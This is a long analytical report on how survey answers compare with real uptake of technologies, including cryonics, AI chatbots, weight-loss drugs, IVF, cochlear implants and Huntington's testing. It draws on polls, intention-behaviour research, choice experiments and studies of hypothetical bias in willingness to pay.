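The Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists* describes a 2022 survey of 244 people involved in cryonics, of whom only about 55% were fully signed up. The society attributes the gap to paperwork and inertia. If the rest had finished signing up, the number of members in the sample would have risen by about 80%, which would matter a great deal to a small provider. The survey recruited mainly from online cryonics communities, so it probably missed people who gave up early and lost interest.

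Some providers have already made joining much easier. Alcor's *FAQ* explains that people can become basic members entirely online, before arranging the money for preservation. Yet CryoComparisons counts only about 650 people in all of Alcor's categories below full membership. Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon has an online form and charges nothing to join or remain a member, though preserving the brain later costs $45,000 (*Services*). CryoComparisons lists it as one of the smaller providers, so free registration has evidently not attracted a rush of members. Its standard method, which uses chemicals rather than extreme cold, may also put some people off.

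### Putting it off

Almost half of Gillett's respondents (49%) said they had not signed up because they had never thought about it before the survey, and 18% said they could do it later. Their median age was 33, so most could expect to live for decades. A healthy person loses little by waiting another month, and can decide to wait again the next month. But waiting for years is risky, because illness can make life insurance unaffordable and someone who dies suddenly has no time to complete the paperwork.

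Most people who say they will sign up for cryonics later probably never do. If they were only delaying, many would sign up before they died. About 3 million Americans die each year, and 6% of them would be 180,000 people, but the number of people preserved worldwide rose only from about 400 in 2020 to 550 in 2026, or roughly 25 a year. Few of the people who died in those years would have resembled Gillett's young respondents, but the survey found no significant difference in interest between age groups.

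### Relatives and waking up alone

Relatives can discourage someone from signing up, and the customer depends on their cooperation when he or she dies. In the Swiss survey, 38% would support a family member's decision to be preserved, 37% were neutral and 25% would not support it. If each of four close relatives independently had a 25% chance of objecting, about a third of would-be customers would face no objection. Even if a single objection always stopped someone from joining, family opposition would reduce membership only about threefold.

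Relatives may object because preservation complicates mourning. Hillenbrink, an ethicist at Utrecht University, argues that people who want to be preserved should give more thought to the loved ones they leave behind. In Gillett's survey, however, only 9% agreed that cryopreservation made death harder for their loved ones.

Being without their relatives after revival was the most common of respondents' greatest concerns, at 45%, ahead of the low chance of success at 32%. Fear of not understanding the society they woke up in was reported by 29%. The same share would be significantly more likely to join if their loved ones did too, but the 2022 survey found that very few people involved in cryonics had persuaded a spouse or close relative to sign up. One person's reluctance can therefore give the rest of the family a reason not to join.

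Being able to specify the conditions under which they would be revived appealed to more people than any other change. About 44% said this would make them significantly more likely to sign up, compared with 37% for a price as low as cremation. A provider could write such instructions into a contract today, but it could not guarantee that anyone would follow them in a century.

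## AI chatbots and companions

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, still the most widely used, in November 2022. A person can try a chatbot for free, get an answer within seconds and stop using it at any time, whereas joining a cryonics provider takes money and paperwork, and any benefit is decades away at best. Chatbots are a good test of whether unease alone keeps people from using a technology, because few practical obstacles could explain why someone abstains.

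### How many people use them

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report that about 49% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever use chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, which would include people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. The newer wording may leave those people out, so the true growth could be slightly larger.

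Pew put everyone who used chatbots less than daily into one group, so weekly figures have to come from surveys that asked about AI in general. The table includes two of these, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026).

| Survey | What it measured | Use it at all | At least weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Chatbots, US adults | 49% | Not reported | 24% |
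| NORC, November 2025 | AI in personal life, US adults | 62% | 37% | 21% |
| Gallup, 2026 | AI in daily life, Americans aged 14 to 29 | 81% | 51% | 22% |

NORC's figure for any use is higher than Pew's even though its survey was earlier, probably because some respondents counted voice assistants or other AI tools. The figures for daily use are much closer.

Worldwide user totals come mainly from the companies, which can count a person with two accounts twice. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population. The number is probably higher now.

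Daily AI use varies a lot between countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the United States, Canada and Britain, 20% used AI daily, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. Gault gives the sample size as more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, gives 15,925.

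### Do worried people use AI less?

Americans' concern about AI did not fall as more of them used it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became famous. Concern then stayed level while the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%.

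Other polls show that worry rose again in the past year. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as in 2023. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's at least partly because Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer.

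NORC asked 1,090 adults about both their opinions of AI and their use of it, so its poll can show whether the worried people are the ones who abstain, which national trends can't. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 31% expected it to make society worse over the next 20 years, compared with 47% of weekly users, 63% of occasional users and 65% of people who never used it.

A forecaster usually needs the reverse, the share of worried people who use AI, which can be calculated from the size of each group. Daily users were 21% of adults, and 31% of them were worried, so worried daily users made up about 6.5% of all adults. Worried people in all four groups made up about 55% of adults, so about 12% of worried people used AI daily (6.5 ÷ 55). The table shows the same calculation for each level of use.

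| Personal use of AI | People who expect AI to make society worse | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | 32% |
| At least weekly | 25% | 50% |
| At all | 55% | 71% |

Worried people were less than half as likely as others to use AI every day, but most still used it sometimes. Worry seems to affect how often people use AI more than whether they use it at all. The estimates are rough because they come from rounded percentages and a fairly small sample, but the gap in daily use is too large for rounding to explain.

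Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds found a similar pattern. About 42% said AI made them anxious, including 60% of those who never used it and 28% of daily users. By the same calculation, about 15% of the anxious group used AI daily and 27% never did, compared with 27% and 13% of everyone else.

Part of the gap may arise because using AI makes people less worried about it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds trust. In its survey, 80% of daily AI users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. But regular use doesn't reliably make people like AI more. In Gallup's survey, the share of daily users who felt excited about AI fell by 18 percentage points in a year, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11.

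Over the same year, anger about AI rose by nine points among all the young people Gallup surveyed, yet they used it about as much as before. If their use depended strongly on their feelings, it should have fallen. Worsening feelings could still have prevented some growth, since use among American adults was rising.

Comparing age groups would mislead a forecaster about individuals. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%). Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 23% and 35%. Young people may have more uses for a chatbot, at work or in their studies, which could easily outweigh their greater worry. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that their concern had risen further by June.

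The difference between men and women fits NORC's results better. Women were more likely than men to expect harm to society (43% versus 36%), but almost as many women as men used chatbots (47% versus 50%). The gap was wider for daily use (20% of women versus 27% of men).

### People who stay away

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, even though they are free and easy to get. When Gottfried and colleagues asked these people why, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason.

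Among non-users, 5% thought they were highly likely to use a chatbot in the next year, and another 16% thought they were somewhat likely to. If both groups did, and no current user stopped, about 60% of adults would be using chatbots by February 2027. If only the 5% did, about 52% would. Use grew by about 11 points a year between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys. A result well above 60% would mean that many people had started after saying they probably wouldn't or weren't sure.

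### Medical advice

One in five American adults now uses chatbots for medical advice, or about two in five chatbot users. In December 2022, Pew found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. But ChatGPT was less than a month old then, so hardly anyone could have been asking it about their health.

But 39% said in 2022 that they would be comfortable, nearly twice the share who now ask chatbots for medical advice. All of today's users could have come from that 39%, so the two figures do not show that anyone overcame their discomfort.

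The questions were also about different situations, so a person could reasonably object to doctors relying on AI and still ask a chatbot about a rash. A patient whose doctor relies on AI may have to live with its mistakes, and may not know that the doctor used it. Someone who asks a chatbot can ignore the answer or check it with a doctor.

Gallup found a five-point drop between 2023 and 2026 in the share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical advice than people do, mostly because more now think its advice is about as good. In 2026, Americans were still more likely to call it worse than better.

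The one-in-five figure probably leaves out some people who get health information from AI. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Someone who looks up a symptom may read one without thinking of it as asking a chatbot for medical advice.

### Companionship

Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend heavily on the definition. In Pew's survey, 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of adults who use the internet had social interactions with AI. It counts people as "AI companion users" if they have used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, so someone who asked for advice after an argument could qualify.

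Many people in this broader group are not very attached to their chatbots. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of these users in which 36% would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all and 24% would miss it a lot. Some 59% would rather talk to friends or family, and 11% would rather talk to the AI.

Use is more common among the young. In the 16-country Gallup study, 68% of young people had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from an 11-country survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life. Neither result applies directly to young Americans, who use AI less than their peers in many other countries.

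Many young people with AI friends do not rate the relationship highly. Almost half of those in Australia rated it as high quality, but only 12% of those in Poland did, and in most countries a medium rating was the most common. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. As Gallup's researchers point out, loneliness may have led them to AI, AI may have affected their social lives, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the AI use.

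There is less evidence on whether young people approve. The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions* describes a YouGov survey in several countries in which 32% of 18- to 24-year-olds said AI companions could improve personal connections and wellbeing, compared with 38% of people aged 25 to 34. The question was about benefits, though, and someone who doubts that an AI friend does any good may still think it acceptable to have one. The similarity between the 32% and Gallup's 33% is a coincidence, since the two surveys covered different ages, countries and topics.

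The Elon survey gives the clearest evidence that people use AI companions despite misgivings, because it measured both use and misgivings in the same people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that a majority of companion users expected AI to deepen social isolation and loneliness. More than a third said their own chatbot agreed with them too much.

Attitudes still seem to matter for differences between countries. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026), which also worked on the Gallup study, surveyed teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States. Brazilian teenagers were the most positive about AI and used it most, while those in France were the most sceptical and used it least. Three countries are too few to show that optimism caused the higher use.

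### Why use can grow without approval

Much of the worry about AI is about society, and one person cannot protect society by giving up a chatbot. Among Americans in Pew's survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. A worker who fears that AI will destroy jobs gains nothing by spending an extra hour writing a report without it, and may fall behind colleagues who use it.

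People can start using a chatbot, and keep using it, without settling their doubts, whereas someone considering laser eye surgery has to decide beforehand whether the risks are acceptable. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots. At least 20% of adults must therefore be in both groups, which means at least two in five chatbot users expected AI to make their information less secure.

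Privacy may matter as much as low cost, since people can confide in a chatbot without anyone they know finding out. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports on 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. About 51% found it easy to do so, compared with 37% for a psychologist. More found it easy to talk to friends (68%) and parents (61%), so ease alone does not explain why young people turn to AI.

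YouGov (2026) found that 15% of people in Australia had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. Privacy makes it easy to confide in a chatbot, but surveys may undercount such use because people can easily choose not to mention it to a pollster. Public disapproval has less effect on use that other people cannot see. Fewer than one in five American non-users said fear of judgement was a reason they avoided chatbots.

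### Use that arrives by default

Companies can also add AI to products that people already have. More American adults read AI search summaries (60%) than use chatbots (49%), so at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10% of adults did not know whether they had read a summary.

Building an assistant into popular software does not guarantee that people will use it. Meta has added its assistant to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, yet only 14% of American adults said they used it. Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and its office software, and 17% said they used it. By comparison, 44% said they used ChatGPT, which most people have to open on purpose. Some people may use the built-in assistants without knowing their names, but convenience is evidently not the only thing that attracts users.

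Using AI that is on by default counts as a choice only if people notice it and can refuse it without giving up something they need. Someone who recognises an AI summary and reads it instead of scrolling past has made a small choice, but someone who doesn't know that AI wrote the summary has not chosen AI, even if they would have been happy to.

If people can easily find a setting and know what it does, keeping the default is reasonable evidence that they accept it. Otherwise they may keep it only because changing it is too much trouble. A fairer test would compare use when a company switches a feature on automatically with use when people have to switch it on themselves.

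Refusing AI is harder at work. Carrier Management (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which about four in ten American workers said their organisation had adopted AI tools. In NORC's surveys, the share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025. Some of the new users wanted to use it, but others may have had to use whatever their employer installed. Among the younger workers Gallup surveyed, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, and 15% said the opposite.

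Under the definition of an optional technology, voluntary uptake should exclude AI use that an employer requires and AI summaries that people read without realising what they are. Pew's 49% for chatbots is a better measure than the 60% for search summaries because using a chatbot usually takes a deliberate step, but the 49% includes people who use one only because their job requires it. Hardly any of the 4% who use chatbots for companionship can be doing so because an employer requires it.

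A default can also make an option easier to take up while leaving the decision to people. Where hospitals test every baby's hearing, for example, surgeons still fit a cochlear implant only after the parents agree. By contrast, a search engine that automatically displays an AI summary does so without first getting the user's agreement.

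## How well stated attitudes predicted uptake

The table compares what people said about each of the eight technologies with how many used it, and has extra rows for a second genetic test and for embryo screening. A comparison is fair only if people were asked about using the technology themselves and those who answered resemble the people counted in the uptake figure.

| Option | What people were asked, who and when | Said yes | Uptake | Fair comparison? |
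|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic surgery | Is it an appropriate use of technology? US adults, 2016 | 62% | 4% had already had it | **No.** The question measured approval |
| Laser eye surgery | Are you open to it? Consumers in Asia, Europe and the US, 2025–26 | At most 41% | Roughly 10% to 13% of US candidates in 25 years | **No.** The survey came later and covered other people |
| Weight-loss drugs | Would a safe and effective drug interest you? US adults, July 2023 | 45% | 15% had used a GLP-1 drug to lose weight by mid-2026 | Partly. The real drugs had drawbacks |
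| Cochlear implants | Which treatment do you choose? 122 patients deaf in one ear | 39% | 22% had the surgery | Yes, for patients like these |
| Huntington's test | Would you take a test? People at risk, before 1986 | About 55% to 80% | 17.4% of people at risk in Britain, 1994–2014 | Partly. The surveys were small and mostly reached people in touch with clinics |
| Lung cancer risk test | Would you take a test? 116 smokers, study published in 2009 | 63% "definitely would" | 38% | Yes. These are the same people |
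| IVF | Would you use it if you could not have a child? US adults, August 1978 | 53% | 2% to 3% of US births now | **No.** Most couples never need it |
| Embryo screening | Would it interest you if you were already having IVF? US adults, study published in 2024 | 82% | No reliable figure | **No** |
| Cryonics | What have you decided to have done with your body? US internet users, July 2020 | 6% | About 0.001% of US adults | **No.** The sample was small and unrepresentative |
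| AI chatbots | Would you be comfortable if your own doctor relied on AI? US adults, December 2022 | 39% | 20% now ask chatbots for medical advice | **No.** These are different uses |

The implant patients and Sanderson and colleagues' smokers are the only groups that researchers followed to see whether people did what they had said they would. Of the patients who chose an implant, 57% later received one, and 45% of the smokers who said they "definitely would" take the test took it. For Huntington's, uptake was between 22% and 32% of the share who had said they would take a test, and for weight-loss drugs it was a third of the share who had expressed interest. These last two ratios compare survey respondents with a different group of people who took the test or used the drugs, so they don't show how many respondents followed through.

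In all four of the fair or partly fair pairs, fewer people acted than had said yes. The survey figure ranged from 1.7 to 4.6 times the uptake figure, so no single correction would have worked for all four.

### How far intentions lead to action

Psychologists have studied the intention-behaviour gap in far more people than these cases cover. Prestwich (2015) summarises a 2002 review by Sheeran that drew on 422 studies of 82,107 people. On average, people's intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in what they went on to do. McDermott (2016) gives the same result as a correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists regard that as a large effect.

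People's intentions can correlate strongly with what they later do and still give a bad forecast. If everyone exercised exactly half as often as they intended, the correlation would be perfect, but a forecast based on their intentions would be double the actual amount.

A correlation also can't show what happens when intentions change. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), by Webb and Sheeran, reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with a control group's. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average treated person would have had stronger intentions than about 75% of the control group, but would have scored higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

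The effect was weaker for exercise. McDermott cites a 2012 meta-analysis of physical activity in which intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.15. The change in behaviour was about a third the size of the change in intention, compared with just over half in the wider set of experiments. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review by Sheeran and Webb, notes that statistical simulations also suggest that changing people's intentions does not guarantee a change in their behaviour.

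Judging by these experiments, if a publicity campaign doubles the share of people who intend to use something, use will probably rise by a smaller proportion. Some of the correlation between intention and use in ordinary studies presumably comes from circumstances that encourage both, such as living near a good clinic, and a campaign does not change those.

### Good rankings and bad totals

Survey answers can help predict who will use a new technology but still be misleading about how many people will. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they will use a new procedure, then check a few years later who did.

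| Answer | Used it | Did not use it | Total | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% |
| No | 12 | 588 | 600 | 2% |
| Everyone | 92 | 908 | 1,000 | 9.2% |

Of the 400 people who said yes, 20% went on to use the procedure, ten times the rate among people who said no. A clinic choosing whom to write to would do very well to start with those 400. But a forecast of 40% uptake, based on the share who said yes, would be more than four times too high.

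The people who said no add little to the total here because so few of them used the procedure. They are the larger group, though, so their effect could easily be greater. If 10% of them had used the procedure, they would have made up 60 of the 140 users, and uptake would have been 14%. A forecast therefore needs separate rates of use for people who said yes and people who said no, and surveys of new technologies usually provide neither.

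### Choice experiments

Health economists use discrete choice experiments to try to approximate real decisions more closely. They ask each person to make a series of choices, usually about ten, between imagined versions of a treatment that differ in features such as cost or side effects. From the answers they estimate how much each feature matters, then predict whether that person would accept the treatment on offer.

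Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies that compared such predictions with what people did. They report two measures:

- Sensitivity was 88%. Of the people who took up the option, the experiments had correctly predicted that 88% would.
- Specificity was 34%. Of the people who did not take it up, the experiments had correctly predicted that only 34% would not.

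The 88% is less impressive given that 76% of people in these studies took up the option. Predicting that everybody would accept would have been right 76% of the time, while the experiments' predictions were right 75% of the time. The predictions were still somewhat informative, since by the paper's counts, 81% of people predicted to accept and 51% of those predicted to decline actually accepted.

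An update, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), pooled ten studies and found more encouraging results, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. But three of the ten studies came from one Dutch team, and without them the figures are 85% and 39%, close to the earlier result. Some of the improvement may also come from a different count of the patients who did not take up a breathing device in a French sleep apnoea study. Quaife and colleagues counted only three, while Zhang and colleagues counted 81.

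Both reviews may overstate the method's accuracy, because researchers often lost track of respondents. Two of the studies had records of real choices for only about a quarter of the people who completed the experiment. If those who took up the option were easier to trace, the predictions will look more accurate than they were.

Choice experiments did not always exaggerate demand. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in Singapore that underestimated how many women would choose an epidural in labour, and one in rural Tanzania that predicted 56.7% of women would give birth at home when 60.8% did. They suggest that people who are calm when they answer a questionnaire can misjudge what they will want when they are more emotional. That could explain the Singapore result, since labour pain is easier to discount in advance.

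The largest errors came from a Dutch study of where patients would go for surgery. It predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its quality, but only 21.7% did, and most went to a nearby one. People may sincerely prefer the better hospital when they compare descriptions, but give more weight to distance when they have to travel.

### What people say they would pay

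Economists measure hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay when the offer is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers put the most effort into choosing. Most of the eight technologies are more like these products than like groceries.

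Estimates for other goods are higher. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found that the median stated amount was 1.35 times the real one in 28 studies, though the gap was far larger in a few. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found an overstatement by a factor of two across 87 studies. Extreme results affect an average a great deal, and researchers differ on whether to keep them. Schmidt and Bijmolt, for example, left out a study in which people said they would pay $109 for something that was really worth $12 to them.

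If people modestly overstate what they would pay, a survey can greatly overestimate how many would buy. Suppose a product costs $100. In a group of 100 people, 10 would pay that much and another 20 would pay between $83 and $99. If everybody overstates their limit by 21%, all 30 will say they would pay $100, which is three times the true number. A forecaster therefore can't reliably correct for the 21% average overstatement by cutting survey demand by a fifth.

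Asking people directly what they would pay was also more accurate than inferring it from their choices between products. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias was about 10 percentage points higher with the indirect methods, although many marketing researchers had assumed it would be lower.

Researchers often use surveys to learn how much a single condition matters. In a KFF survey, interest in weight-loss drugs fell from 45% to 16% when people imagined that their insurance would not pay for them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that checking the average answer against reality does not validate such comparisons. For example, people might accurately state what they would pay for an ordinary food product but exaggerate how much more they would pay if it had a sustainability label.

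Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both a treatment and whether the stakes were real. In some, hypothetical stakes raised the average answer but reduced the apparent effect of the treatment, or did the reverse. The 29-point fall in KFF's poll is therefore weak evidence of how much insurance affects use, even though some of the poll's figures came close to later uptake.

### Buying new products

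Companies face much the same forecasting problem when they launch a product. *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews 60 years of research on it. A typical survey asks how likely people are to buy a product within a given number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". The answers correlate with sales but predict them imperfectly. Someone who fully intends to buy a car may lose their job, or the model may arrive late and get poor reviews.

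Purchases are harder to forecast for products unlike anything people have owned. Alexander (2008) compared such "really new" products with improved versions of familiar ones in three field studies. Fewer people formed long-term intentions to buy the really new products, and those who did were less likely to follow through. The difference in follow-through grew with time. People who intended to buy the improved versions were also more likely to have made a concrete plan to do so. This fits the cryonics survey, in which about four in five of those who had chosen preservation had done nothing to arrange it.

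One remedy is to discount the answers. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002), by Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, concludes that forecasters need a conversion scale to turn stated intentions into true ones. The simplest such scale assigns each answer a probability of uptake. The smokers' results give probabilities of 45% for "definitely would" and 26% for any other answer.

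Applying that scale to another test shows how poorly it can travel. If between 55% and 80% of people at risk of Huntington's say they would take a test, it gives this forecast:

- Lower end: 55% × 45% + 45% × 26% = about 36%
- Upper end: 80% × 45% + 20% × 26% = about 41%

That is better than taking the survey at face value, but still more than twice the British uptake of 17.4%. The smokers could take their test over the internet, and its result could not show that they would certainly develop an incurable disease. A scale derived from one option can predict uptake of a new one only if the two are similar, which is hard to establish for a radical technology before anyone has used it.

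### Is a no more reliable than a yes?

Several researchers say that people who do not intend to do something seldom do it. Langston and colleagues call it "very rare" and say that nobody took the Huntington's test without intending to. Morwitz says that unplanned purchases are less common than abandoned plans. The meta-analysis *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts that gap at 48% and attributes it to people who intended to exercise but did not.

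When few people use an option, most of those who say they won't use it will be right, even if they answer at random. In the invented survey, 98% of those who said no did not use the procedure, but 91% of all respondents didn't use it either. The Huntington's claim has the same weakness. Rough British figures suggest that fewer than 2% of people at risk take the test in any one year, so even random no answers would be right about 95% of the time over three years.

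Choice experiments allow a better test because uptake varied widely between them. The next table covers six of the studies, using counts from Zhang and colleagues. The predictions come from a statistical model of each person's choices, so they are only roughly equivalent to a spoken yes or no.

| Real choice | Uptake among everyone | Predicted users who used it | Predicted non-users who did not |
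|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia screening, Britain | 96% | 98% | 10% |
| Bowel cancer screening, Netherlands | 92% | 92% | 23% |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn, Netherlands | 84% | 85% | 26% |
| Treatment for latent tuberculosis, Canada | 75% | 84% | 81% |
| Heart health check at a pharmacy, Scotland | 29% | 33% | 88% |
| Advice session on alcohol, Thailand | 27% | 22% | 71% |

Where nearly everybody took up the offer, most of the predicted refusals were wrong. Where fewer than a third did, most of the predicted refusals were right, but most of the predicted acceptances were wrong. The reliability of each kind of prediction therefore depended heavily on how common uptake was, which a forecaster does not know in advance. In Thailand, the people predicted to attend were slightly less likely to do so than the others.

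Of the six studies, only the tuberculosis study had predictions of uptake and of refusal that were both right at least 80% of the time. Only 19% of the people predicted to refuse treatment started it, compared with 75% of everyone in the study.

A professional's offer may have persuaded some people who were expected to refuse. In the chlamydia study, women filled in the questionnaire before an appointment where a doctor offered the test. Only 2 of the 21 women the model predicted would decline did so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have prepared them for the discussion. In the vaccine study, *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015), 17 of the 23 parents predicted to refuse had their baby vaccinated. These groups are small, but the predictions of refusal were wrong too often to support the idea that a no is always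 more reliable than a yes.

Weight-loss drugs look like a stronger counterexample, because the product improved after the poll. In 2023 only 14% of Americans were interested in a drug if they might regain the weight after stopping, slightly below the 15% who had used one to lose weight by mid-2026. These could be largely the same people only if nearly all of the 14% followed through, which would be very surprising, since only about half of the implant patients and the most willing smokers did. If half of the 14% became users, they would make up 7% of adults. The other 8% of adults who used a drug would have come from the 86% who had not said yes, about one in eleven of them.

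Those people may have been right about themselves in 2023, when they were judging a drug with a serious drawback and few of them knew anyone who had taken it. Much of the growth came before the price cuts and the pill, so familiarity and better supply may have changed more minds than lower prices or easier use did.

IVF is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Some people who said no in 1978 may well have used it later, since success rates improved and approval rose, at least in Australia. But the 53% who were already willing were more than enough to account for every user so far. Most of today's patients were also children or not yet born in 1978. A 25-year-old woman who said no in Gallup's poll that August would have been in her forties by 2000, when IVF was still less common than it is now. The growth since then shows that a poll can become outdated as one generation replaces another,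 even if no one who was polled changes their mind.

When people say they would not use a technology, their answer is therefore reliable for a few years if the product, its price and the way it is offered stay the same. If the technology is improving quickly, their answer is better treated as a refusal of the current version.

### Which questions predict best

Asking people whether they plan to take up an option should predict uptake better than asking whether they find it acceptable. Langston and colleagues note that the gap between attitudes and behaviour is even wider than the gap between intentions and behaviour, and the smokers' study is consistent with this.

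A survey meant to predict uptake should question people who are eligible for the option and have a reason to use it. Gallup's IVF poll gave a sensible forecast only when combined with the share of women who needed the treatment. A survey of the general public can still be useful if it identifies eligible respondents and reports their answers separately.

The survey question should also state a price and describe the main drawbacks together, as a buyer would encounter them. KFF's weight-loss poll mentioned drawbacks one at a time, and even that brought the answers much closer to later use.

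A short time limit helps because intentions to buy unfamiliar products may weaken with time, as Alexander's results suggest, and because a forecaster who asks about the next year can soon check the answers. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz also recommend asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they will have an operation can then say so, rather than choose between two misleading answers.

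For laser eye surgery, a good question might be "What is the chance that you will have this operation in the next 12 months, if it costs you $4,000?" Researchers would describe the common side effects to short-sighted adults whom a clinic had found suitable, then ask them the question. The lens maker STAAR asked people whether they were open to having the surgery at some point in their lives, which is much less useful for forecasting.

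Zhang and colleagues found that choice experiments done in clinics were better than those done elsewhere at identifying people who would decline, perhaps because the decision felt more real to patients in a clinic. Few of the studies compared settings directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Researchers usually put even a well-designed question to one person, but other people often influence the decision. Zhang and colleagues describe a choice experiment on prostate cancer treatment that researchers abandoned during early testing because patients' doctors and partners had too much influence to ignore. In another experiment, on childhood vaccination, the views of people such as partners and doctors affected mothers' choices far more than the vaccine's features did. Researchers surveying people about embryo screening or cryonics could ask what a partner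 would say, and ideally ask the partner too.

Pew's question to Americans who do not use chatbots meets several of these conditions. It was about their own use, within the next year, of a product they could already get. If Pew contacts the same people again in 2027, it could calculate what share of those who gave each answer had started using chatbots, including the large majority who said they were unlikely to start or were unsure.

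## Why some options spread quickly and others stalled

Options that drew similar survey answers went on to have very different uptake, so the differences probably have more to do with the options themselves and how people came to be offered them. The table rates each option on seven features. A plus sign means that the feature probably helped uptake, a minus sign that it probably hindered it, and ± that its effect was mixed.

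| Option | Quick, visible benefit | Low price to user | Little effort | Easy to stop or undo | Weak substitute | Professional offers it | Others seen using it | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | + | + | + | + | ± | − | + | 49% of US adults in just over three years |
| Weight-loss drugs | + | ± | ± | + | + | ± | + | 15% of US adults in five years |
| Cochlear implants, babies | ± | + | − | − | ± | + | ± | 98% in Australia |
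| Cochlear implants, adults | ± | ± | − | − | − | − | − | About 10.5% in Australia in 23 years |
| Laser eye surgery | + | − | ± | − | − | − | ± | Roughly 10% to 13% of US candidates in 25 years |
| Cosmetic injections | + | ± | + | + | ± | − | ± | 2% of US adults by 2016 |
| Cosmetic surgery | + | − | − | − | ± | − | ± | 4% of US adults by 2016 |
| Huntington's test | − | + | ± | − | − | − | − | 17.4% in Britain in 21 years |
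| IVF for infertility | ± | − | − | − | ± | + | ± | 2% to 3% of US births |
| Embryo screening | − | − | − | − | − | ± | − | No reliable figure |
| Cryonics | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | About 0.001% of US adults |

The ratings are rough judgements made in hindsight. An observer in 1999, when laser surgery was booming, might well have given it more plus signs.

### What separates fast from slow

Chatbots, weight-loss drugs and implants for babies reached the largest shares of their possible users. No single feature separates these three from the rest. Price comes closest, since none of the three has a minus sign for it and five of the other eight do. But the Huntington's test is free on the NHS, and most people at risk still don't take it. Visibility also seems to matter, but people notice an option more once many others use it, so visibility may be a result of fast growth as well as a cause.

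High uptake seems to have come about in two ways. People who try a chatbot or a weight-loss drug notice a benefit within minutes or weeks, and they can start without deciding whether to continue. An implant for a baby has neither advantage, but in Australia the health system approaches parents and pays for most of the treatment, and a well-timed offer can apparently lead people to accept an option that takes a great deal of effort.

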